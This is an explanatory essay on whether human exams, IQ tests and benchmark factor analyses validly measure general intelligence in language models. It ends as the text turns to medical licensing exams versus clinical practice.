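Here θ is a person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. If a is 1.5 and b is 0, someone one standard deviation above average has an 82% chance of answering correctly, and someone one standard deviation below has an 18% chance. A publisher would keep that question. If a were only 0.1, the chances would be 52% and 48%, and the publisher would drop the question. A very easy question is also of little use, because nearly everyone gets it right.

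Roschelle, in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, points out that this method offers no guarantee for test-takers that aren't human, because publishers fit the curves to people's answers. Publishers also drop questions that nearly everyone can answer, so exams leave out most of what people have in common. For example, Davis notes in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* that exams don't ask whether it is possible to fold a watermelon, because anyone able to sit the exam would know. Davis was writing in the time of GPT-3, when a program could pass a school science test and still be unable to answer the watermelon question. Today's models answer such questions easily, but an exam score still isn't evidence of abilities that the examiners took for granted.

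### How well scores predict work and grades

A test score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts something outside the test. For decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998). Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put it at 0.31 in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

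Both figures are derived from much lower raw correlations. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3. Schmidt and Hunter argued that these were too low, partly because ratings of job performance are imprecise and partly because of range restriction. An employer can only measure the performance of people it has hired. If it hired people with high scores, their scores cover a narrower range than those of all applicants, which lowers the correlation.

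Researchers correct for this with a formula, and the result depends heavily on how much bunching they assume. For example, a raw correlation of 0.28 rises to 0.50 if the employees' scores have half the spread of the applicants' scores, but only to 0.31 if they have nine tenths of the spread.

Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers assumed too much bunching. In about 80% of the studies, employers tested people who already had the job and had almost never been hired based on that test, so the scores should have been only slightly bunched. But the earlier researchers corrected these studies with figures from the other 20%, in which employers tested applicants and followed up the ones they hired. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), by some of Sackett's group, covers only studies from this century, with 40,740 people in 153 samples.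 It finds a raw correlation of 0.16 between test scores and job performance, or 0.22 after correction.

The table translates the three estimates into odds, on the assumption that test scores and job performance both follow bell curves.

| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that someone in the top half on the test is in the top half at work |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Revised estimate, 20th-century studies | 0.31 | 60% |
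| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 57% |

The dispute isn't over. Critics say that scores are bunched in studies of existing employees too. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett and colleagues answer that, if employers hire the same share of applicants, scores will be more bunched when the test itself is used to select people than when it is given later to people selected by something else. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports the use of these tests in hiring and admissions.

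Research on the SAT faces the same difficulty. Students with higher scores tend to get better grades at college, but a college only has grades for the applicants it admitted. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of a different kind of admissions test, reports that one side of the debate over correcting raw correlations would raise them by at most 30%, and the other by 30% to more than 70%.

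Even by the highest estimate, an IQ score only loosely predicts how well someone will do a particular job. Tests closer to the job predict performance better. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, structured interviews correlate with job performance at 0.42 and tests of job knowledge at 0.40. However, these studies mostly compare people who do the same work, which leaves out part of what IQ scores predict. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) presents evidence that general ability also predicts the level of occupation people reach.

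### Why a short test works for people

A test that takes an hour or two can predict years of study or work only because people are alike in many ways that the test doesn't measure. They can keep only a few things in mind at once, they get tired, and they forget most of what they read. They have also had roughly similar amounts of time to learn.

Two people of the same age who grew up speaking the same language have usually met many of the same words. If one of them scores far higher on a vocabulary test, a likely reason is that this person is quicker at working out meanings from context, which is useful in many other situations. A language model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its enormous vocabulary is no sign that it learns words quickly.

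### The measurement model

Psychologists can write down the link between a score and the trait behind it as an equation. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the standard version to argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests:

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

- X_i is the score on question or task i.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the trait, such as reasoning ability, which nobody can observe directly.
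- α_i is the score we would expect from someone whose trait is at zero, which is the average if the scale is centred there.
- λ_i is the loading, the amount by which the score rises when the trait rises by one unit.
- ε_i is everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky guess or a distraction.

If X_i and ξ each have a standard deviation of 1, the loading is the correlation between them, and its square is the share of the variation in scores that the trait accounts for.

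Psychologists who infer a trait from a score are running this equation backwards, so they need to know α and λ. They estimate both from a sample of people. The estimates apply to another group only if the test has measurement invariance, which has a formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, group) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that if we know a test-taker's level of the trait, also knowing their group should not change the scores we expect. An English vocabulary test fails this condition if we use it to compare the intelligence of native speakers with that of people who began learning English last year, because the learners will score lower at the same level of intelligence. A weaker form of invariance requires only that the loadings are the same in both groups.

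Digit span, a part of many IQ tests, shows how invariance can fail for a language model. An examiner reads out longer and longer strings of digits, and the person repeats each one until they can no longer do it. Suppose the longest string has nine digits, the average person can repeat six (α = 6), and each standard deviation of memory ability adds one more (λ = 1). Someone who repeats all nine probably has a much better memory than average. Good short-term memory also helps with things like mental arithmetic, so the examiner learns something about those abilities too.

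A language model can copy the digits from its input, which is still available when it generates its answer. Practically every current model could do this whether or not it was good at reasoning, so for models α is 9 and λ is about 0, which means the trait has almost no effect on the score. The model's score is therefore not evidence of an unusually good memory, although the same score from a person is.

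Most IQ tasks are harder for a model than digit span, which it can do by copying its input. It can't complete a new pattern of shapes that way, so its score must reflect some ability. It is hard to know which ability, and whether it comes with the other abilities that accompany it in people.

GPT-4o scored only 64 on Tracking AI's unpublished puzzles, although it answered around 90% of the questions on an SAT practice test. Hardly anyone would get both results. An examiner who saw only the puzzle score and treated it like a person's would have doubted that GPT-4o could read well enough to take the SAT. The leading models now do well on both kinds of test, but this doesn't show that the two abilities depend on each other in models as they seem to in people.

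Researchers can also ask models how they solved a puzzle. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes one such experiment in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. Her group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other models puzzles made of coloured grids, each of which depended on a simple concept, such as inside and outside. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. For their other correct grids, the models gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples but missed the intended concept.

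A model's explanation may not match what it did, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They suggest the puzzles are a less reliable sign of the intended ability in models than in people. But a figure of 70% would be unlikely if the puzzles didn't measure that ability in models at all.

### A pulse in a robot arm

Sühr and colleagues compare testing a model's intelligence with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, and nobody would take a reading of zero to mean the robot was dead. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without first checking that the test works for models. Publishers calibrated the test on a population that doesn't include the model, and the trait itself may not exist in the same form in a system without a body or a social life.

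The comparison with a pulse goes too far in assuming that a language model cannot reason. We already know that a robot arm has no heart, but whether a language model can reason is still disputed.

Sühr and colleagues draw their evidence from a personality test in which people say how strongly they agree with each of 60 statements. They gave it to GPT-4 100 times, with a setting that allowed its answers to vary. Psychologists use one of the statements, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, as a sign of open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, this statement had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation in their answers. In GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, which is about 6% of the variation, and the statement's loadings on the other four personality traits were also below 0.3. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the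 60 statements, and the researchers had to leave those out of the analysis.

The result shows that a human test can stop working when a model takes it, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence tests, because the statement is about personality and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The analysis also treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 different people, although the runs differ mainly by chance. If one person took the test on 100 different days, we wouldn't expect the answers to vary as they do between 100 people. Sühr and colleagues accept that this treatment is disputable. They also report that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to answer as different characters, did not produce invariance. A better check on IQ tests would be to give the same tasks to many different models and compare the loadings with those of people.

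Sühr and colleagues also explain how a model could get a human-looking personality score without having any personality. Personality tests include opposite statements, such as being outgoing and being quiet, and the scoring reverses one of them. If half the statements are reversed, a program that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other. Its average is 3, and people's averages on the five traits were between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. A researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that the program had a normal personality.

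### The 960-line program

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that scored an average of 96.27 on twelve IQ tests. According to a later paper, the program was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

The program identified each question's type by searching for keywords, such as "number" and "sequence", and then applied rules for that type. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it could check whether the numbers went up by equal steps and answer 19. It could also check for equal ratios, squares, and series in which each number is the sum of the previous two. For questions that asked for letters to complete two words, it searched a list of 25,143 words.

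Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read. It had no rules for many common question types, including pictures, directions and picking the odd one out. For questions it couldn't process, they gave it the average mark for guessing, a quarter of a mark when there are four options. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. The psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of the twelve tests, and the program averaged about 106 on those and about 78 on the other four. "Average IQ" is therefore a generous description, although a person who averaged 106 on eight tests would certainly be able to do other things, unlike the program.

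In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems take IQ tests. His first target was IBM's Watson, which had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and he doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that the 2003 program had already done much of what he asked. If Detterman chose tasks that the program would fail, they argued, his test would work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It would separate people from the machines of the day, but its designers would have to replace it as machines improved. Language models have saturated one test after another since 2023, which fits that prediction.

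Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also explain why g loadings from people don't carry over to machines. Completing a series has a high loading in people, but a short program can do it. Reading distorted letters probably has a very low loading, because almost everyone can do it without thinking, but it was hard for machines in 2012. Psychologists can't simply calculate new loadings for machines, because a loading is a correlation across a population, and there is no natural population of machines. Programmers can even write a program that fails easy questions and passes difficult ones.

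Their own solution was to define difficulty mathematically. Hernández-Orallo had earlier helped design a series-completion test in which the difficulty of a question was roughly the length of the shortest program that could generate the series. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But the 2003 program did slightly better than people on this test too, so a precise definition of difficulty was evidently not enough to stop a specialised program from passing.

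The 2003 program shows that a machine can get an average score on some IQ tests without general intelligence, but it is a poor model of how a language model gets its score. The program's rules explained every answer it gave, and it could do nothing that the rules didn't cover. Developers do not write rules for shape puzzles into a language model, and the same model that solves the puzzles can also write software and explain a contract. The comparison would be closer if developers had trained the model on very large numbers of IQ-style puzzles, because its score might then reflect practice at a narrow kind of task, much as the student's program reflected a careful study of old tests.

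### Whether the trait matters

Nobody needs another SAT paper filled in or another grid of shapes completed. These tasks are worth setting only because of what the results predict, and test publishers established those predictions for people. When people want the task itself done, the trait behind the solution doesn't matter. If a model proves a theorem, for example, mathematicians have the proof whether or not the model has g. This is a good reason to judge models by theorems and working software, but it doesn't support inferences from exams.

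Sühr and colleagues accept that tests can also be used to rank models against one another. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' scores changed considerably but their order stayed much the same. A test that measures no human trait can therefore still help a developer judge whether a new model is better than the last one. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A comparison between a model and a person never meets that condition.

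Supporters of the argument from exams can also correctly say that models might be intelligent even though nobody has established that IQ tests measure intelligence in them. Sühr and colleagues similarly say that we cannot prove that language models lack personality, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo leave open whether a version of g exists for machines.

If a human test has not been validated for language models, a model's score is weaker evidence about its ability to reason, and neither a low score nor a high one is proof. The strength of the evidence also depends on the task. A perfect score on a digit span test should not change anyone's opinion of a model's intelligence. Success on new puzzles should change it somewhat, and success on many different kinds of new problem should change it more, because it becomes harder to find a separate narrow explanation for each.

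### Proposals for validating AI tests

Tests written specially for AI have similar problems. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity. Questions from human exams or other existing sources appeared in 38.2% of the benchmarks. Just 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

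Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. For example, designers should define the ability they want to measure, make sure that a model can't fail for an unrelated reason, such as a strict answer format, and choose questions that represent the whole range of the task. Exams written for people often don't cover that range. A mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it may be a bad guide to how the model handles awkward ones.

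Mitchell wants AI researchers to use control experiments, as psychologists do with animals and babies. Her example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans could not answer if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had a real and impressive ability to notice small changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping, but he could not do arithmetic. Pfungst found this out by changing the conditions, and asking more questions in the usual way would not have revealed it.

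Freiesleben recommends that researchers set out a nomological network before they write any questions. This is a description of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to particular tasks, an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. If reasoning in models resembles reasoning in people, a model that is good at continuing series should also tend to be good at logical deductions and planning, and its reasoning should be related to its working memory. If researchers don't find these relationships, either the test or the theory is wrong. This would be easier to check in models than in people, because a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired.

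Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in the trait cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for now, since researchers have traced only fairly narrow behaviours to particular parts of a model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports a particular use of the score. Their approach avoids the question of what exists inside the model, but in Freiesleben's view it gives too little guidance on what "reasoning" means.

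Freiesleben would start with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities and change it where models differ, partly because people will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start with how models differ from one another, and to name new traits if the human ones don't fit. The choice affects Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, which is based on the human theory. If abilities divide up differently in models, a model's total still records which tasks it could do, but the headings those tasks appear under may mean little. Freiesleben's plan seems more practical because it supplies predictions researchers can test now.

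Researchers need to avoid a circular argument, whichever traits they choose. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new benchmark, "IntelliBench", whose designers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on other benchmarks. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement counts against IntelliBench. Scores on different tests tend to rise together across models, but the common cause might be the amount of computing used in training, which may or may not be the same as intelligence.

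## The case that success across many tests shows general intelligence

A single exam score is weak evidence of general intelligence, because it often has a narrow explanation. The 2003 program that averaged 96 on IQ tests, for example, had rules for a few types of question. The argument from breadth is that a current language model can answer law exam questions, prove theorems, translate between dozens of languages and write software, and a separate narrow explanation for each is hard to believe. A second, statistical argument starts from the finding that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do.

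### One system, many subjects

Most earlier AI programs that matched or beat people did so in only one area. IBM's Deep Blue played chess, and MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections. In 2023, GPT-4 did well on exams in many subjects, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of those exams.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, presents an early version of the argument. They tested a pre-release version of GPT-4 on new and difficult tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI. In November 2023, Google DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI noted that some experts saw "sparks" of AGI in the latest models and that others thought the models already were AGI.

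Its example of the bolder view was an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, describe five ways in which the models of 2023 were general:

- They covered any topic that people had written about online.
- They performed many kinds of task, such as summarising, explaining and customer support.
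- They could work with images as well as text, and in some cases with sound, video or robots.
- They used dozens of languages, and could translate between pairs for which they had seen no example translations.
- They could learn a new task from the user's instructions, or from a few examples.

The last of these matters most to the argument. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig invent the "equiantonym", a pair of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters, and ask a model for examples. No engineer planned for that task. A language model will attempt anything that someone can describe to it, while a narrow system performs only the tasks its designers had in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models with ENIAC, the slow, unreliable 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

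Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not rely on exam results. They accepted that a person who passes a law or medical exam can usually do many related things, but that developers often tune a model to the exact types of question on the test. They wrote that the models of 2023 were "of course not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors".

In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a similar case in a comment in *Nature*. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains that they look for both breadth, meaning ability in many areas, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

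1. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges who chatted by text took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.
2. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, since hardly any human reaches it. They also point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, often after a short conversation.

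### Objections to the argument from breadth

Some critics hold that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Other critics object that models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked, and would still count as intelligent if its answers were accurate. They also respond to the objection that models confidently make false statements by pointing out that people have false memories. These answers appear in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site with replies from readers.

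These are good answers to anyone who thinks intelligence requires a body or goals, but they fit less well with the definition Chen and colleagues started from. One reader, Daniel Story, points out that some human tasks involve moving around and handling things, so a disembodied alien could be intelligent and still fail a definition based on what humans can do. Similarly, an oracle without goals that only answers questions might be brilliant and still be unable to run a laboratory.

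Chen and colleagues also consider the objection that models need far more data than children to learn a concept. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so the example gives no reason to reject his definition.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by answers alone. He writes in reply to the Daily Nous post that an enormous look-up table could in principle store a good response to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Language models can't work this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows that the table is physically impossible, but says its size doesn't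 matter because he only wants to show that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. He adds that language models prove a much smaller unintelligent system can give good answers, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

Maudlin's other, stronger point is that when we infer intelligence from what a person writes, we also know that the writer has a human brain. Our knowledge of how a model produces its answers is relevant in the same way, and using it isn't prejudice.

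In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their published reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment or lower their confidence, while models tended to give a confident rating anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from very different processes, and that success on benchmarks, even many of them, is not enough to establish general intelligence.

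A model could be intelligent even if it reaches its answers differently from people, and Chen and colleagues accept that models are an "alien" kind of intelligence. The difference matters more for predicting how a model will do on something new. If a person and a model give the same answers to 100 questions for different reasons, their answers are more likely to diverge when the questions change than those of two people who reasoned the same way.

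Quattrociocchi and colleagues also play down models' solutions to isolated Erdős problems (questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős), because some of the problems were obscure and the solutions combined known techniques. AI systems have since solved harder and better-known problems.

The argument from breadth depends on which tasks we count. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over a whole range of tasks:

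E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is how well the model does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how likely each task is to come up. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of exam-like tasks and 30% of all others. Its generality is 84% if nine in ten of the tasks in Q are exam-like, but 36% if only one in ten are. Dozens of exams cover many subjects, but nearly all of them ask the candidate to read a question and write or choose an answer. Success on them is therefore strong evidence that a model can handle many subjects, but much weaker evidence that it can handle many kinds of task.

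### How factor analysis works

The statistical argument uses factor analysis, the method psychologists use to find g in people. Researchers apply it to a population of models instead.

Suppose they give several hundred models tests in mathematics, law and biology. Across the models, mathematics correlates with law at 0.72 and with biology at 0.63, and law correlates with biology at 0.56. If a single factor produces all three correlations, each of them is the product of two loadings (λ):

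λ_maths × λ_law = 0.72

λ_maths × λ_biology = 0.63

λ_law × λ_biology = 0.56

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives λ_maths² = 0.81, so the loading for mathematics is 0.9. The loadings for law and biology are then 0.8 and 0.7. The squared loadings, which give the factor's share of the variation in each test, are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. On average, the factor accounts for about 65% of the variation.

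The equations for three tests can be solved exactly, so researchers need a fourth test to check whether one factor is enough. If history correlates with mathematics at 0.54, its loading must be 0.6, and it should correlate with law at 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6). If the actual correlation with law is 0.75, law and history must have something else in common, perhaps long reading passages, and the researchers add a second factor. Real data never fit perfectly, so a computer searches for the loadings that fit best.

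Some researchers use a simpler method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. Unlike factor analysis, it does not account separately for errors that affect only one test.

### What researchers found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, say they were the first to apply factor analysis to a population of language models. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed an even larger sample and also describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues that used principal components. The most recent of these analyses, *BenchMIRT*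 (2026) from the research institute Ai2, applies a version of item response theory that models several abilities to more than 34,000 individual questions.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation between tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general factor, with 66% |
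| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | not given | First component has about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Largest factor has 72% of the shared variation in the simplest analysis |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 | not given | Two dimensions, general reasoning and safety |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the methods differ and Kearns's figure leaves out variation specific to one test. But the correlations are high. According to Ilić and Gignac, mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. The general factor on these tests is therefore stronger in models than in people.

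Part of that strength probably comes from the choice of tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests use questions from the same multiple-choice collection, MMLU, and none of the twelve covers spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. They acknowledge that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. Their original model, which put a general factor above four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, didn't work, and they had to try several models before finding one that fitted acceptably.

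Surprisingly, the lowest correlation in the data, 0.35, is between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, while scores on European history and health knowledge correlate at 0.94. The two mathematics sets were short, and the models averaged only 31% to 33% on them, where guessing would give 25%. Much of the difference between models' scores on these sets was therefore probably luck, which lowers the correlation.

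Burnell and colleagues' three factors, which they call comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, could still reflect a general ability. The factors are positively correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, and analysts can often describe the same data either as several related factors or as one general factor with smaller ones beneath it. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, which scored above 3 on it when no other model scored more than about 1. The study covered only 29 models, and the statistical fit was poor. The LSAT, the only test in the set taken from a graduate admissions exam, didn't belong to any of the three factors in one of the two analyses.

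Epoch AI, a research group, gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks by fitting the curve that test publishers use for exam questions, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a question. This allows comparisons between two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. But the method assumes that each model has one overall capability, so the index isn't evidence that it does. Evidence would have to come from how well the curve predicts scores that researchers left out of the calculation.

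### Size, data and shared training

Correlated test scores are harder to interpret in language models than in people, because some models have a thousand times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as others. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so size alone could make scores on different tests rise and fall together.

Researchers can estimate how much of a correlation is due to size. If size accounts for 30% of the variation in each of two tests, it would produce a correlation of 0.30 between them on its own. When the observed correlation is 0.64, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of size is:

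(0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.49

Kearns measured the effect of model size using real scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the usual level in people.

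Kearns suspects that the dominant factor in such studies mainly reflects the language models' size, and reports that it disappears in a new statistical model that includes size. The largest factors in that model account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But a version without size gives almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. Both versions also convert the scores to a scale suited to the S-shaped curve along which scores rise with size. This conversion, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the 72% factor.

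Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that model size alone doesn't explain what the tests have in common. Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the highest fifth of scores on it, using a formula fitted to the lower scores. Kearns's method, which used the models' results on other tests, predicted better than size alone on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 3.56. Ruan and colleagues' method had an error of 1.47, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

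None of this separates ability from what developers put into a model. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text and in the computing used to train them. Ilić and Gignac wanted to examine such differences but could not get the information for enough models. Burnell and colleagues knew the amount of training text for some of their models and found no clear relationship between it and any factor, but the amounts hardly varied. Contamination could also contribute, because training a model on material that resembled several popular tests would raise its scores on all of them together.

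More training could raise a model's scores on many tests by giving it a general ability or by giving it many separate skills at once. Either would produce much the same correlations between scores, so tracing the correlations to training doesn't rule out a general ability.

### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence. They cite an earlier paper by Gignac and Eva Szodorai that distinguishes intelligence from achievement. Achievement is knowledge and skill gained from training, such as a good French vocabulary. Intelligence, in their sense, shows in tasks that are new to the test-taker, such as quickly working out the grammar of an invented language.

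Knowledge and intelligence usually go together in people, who have had roughly similar amounts of time to learn. But developers can train one model on a hundred times as much material as another, so a model may know more than other models simply because it was trained on more.

Most of the tests in these studies are closer to achievement tests than to intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac's set includes history, law, medicine and school mathematics, and they concede that even the tests they chose for reasoning were not very good measures of it. The factor they found could therefore be general achievement. Equiantonyms and other made-up tasks are better evidence of intelligence, though a newly worded task can still resemble thousands of others in the training data.

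The distinction is crucial under ARC Prize's definition of AGI but matters little under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by the work a system can do, regardless of how it learned to do it.

### Whether one ability is at work

Even a strong general factor doesn't show that any model has a single underlying ability. Countries that win many Olympic swimming medals also tend to win many in athletics, because some countries have more people and more money for sport. This pattern doesn't require a country to have a single athletic ability, and hardly any of its swimmers could win a race on the track.

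The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument about human intelligence in 1916. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 60 of them, picked at random, any two tests will share about 36 skills. If all the skills count equally, the scores will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6, which is close to the averages in Burnell et al. and Kearns. Factor analysis would show a strong general factor, even though the example contains no general ability.

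Dhar and colleagues argue that a system can be general without having one underlying intelligence, so we don't need to settle whether models have one. This seems right if we define AGI by breadth. The question still matters for prediction, because a single general ability would give us more reason to expect a model to succeed on a task unlike any we have tested.

Researchers could separate these explanations by experiment, which is easier with models than with people. They could train several copies of a model, each with extra material in a different subject, and test every copy in all the subjects. If extra mathematics also improved legal reasoning and planning, that would suggest a shared ability, whereas improvement only in mathematics would make separate skills more likely. They could also train many models of the same size on the same amount of text, varying only the training method,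 and see whether scores in different subjects still rose together.

The evidence on changes in training is indirect. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). A change that helps one ability and harms another is hard to explain if all abilities depend on a single quantity. But these were different models from different companies, so something other than this training may have caused the pattern.

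Another check would be to write tasks that are less and less like the training data. If the factor is achievement, it should predict scores less well as the tasks become less familiar. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on ARC Prize's puzzles, which test how well a system handles new problems, with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The models that did best on the puzzles were not always the ones people preferred. This is weak evidence that the factor predicts less well on unfamiliar tasks, because people may vote for an answer's style as well as its quality.

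### What an exam score predicts

Whatever produces the common factor, it supports the modest inference that a model that does better than most others on one text-based test will probably do better than most on another. If scores follow bell curves and the correlation between two tests is 0.64, a model in the top half on one test has about a 72% chance of being in the top half on the other. With a correlation of 0.48, the chance is 66%.

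Ai2 tested a similar inference on individual questions. Its method estimated each model's abilities from some questions and predicted whether the model would answer others correctly. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumed each model would do about as well on every question as it did on the benchmark overall. All 100 models dated from March 2025 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones.

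The inference is weaker for other kinds of tasks. Ai2 found a safety dimension because ten of its sixteen benchmarks were about safety, and it notes that a different mix of tests could produce different dimensions. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If no model in the sample can remember last week's conversation, all of them score zero on a test of it. Identical scores can't correlate with scores on other tests, so researchers have to leave the test out, and the general factor looks as strong as before.

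## From passing a licensing exam to doing the job

A person has to pass an exam to practise medicine or law. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, and language models now score close to the maximum on medical licensing questions. If exam success carries over to practical work, it should do so in these two professions. Researchers have tested this much more thoroughly in medicine than in law.

### What an exam question supplies

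Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, imagine a patient who writes to ChatGPT, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes. When the researchers sent this message in July 2026, ChatGPT's reply began with possible causes and home care, such as small sips of water and bland food. It asked about other medical conditions only at the end, which a very sick person might not reach.

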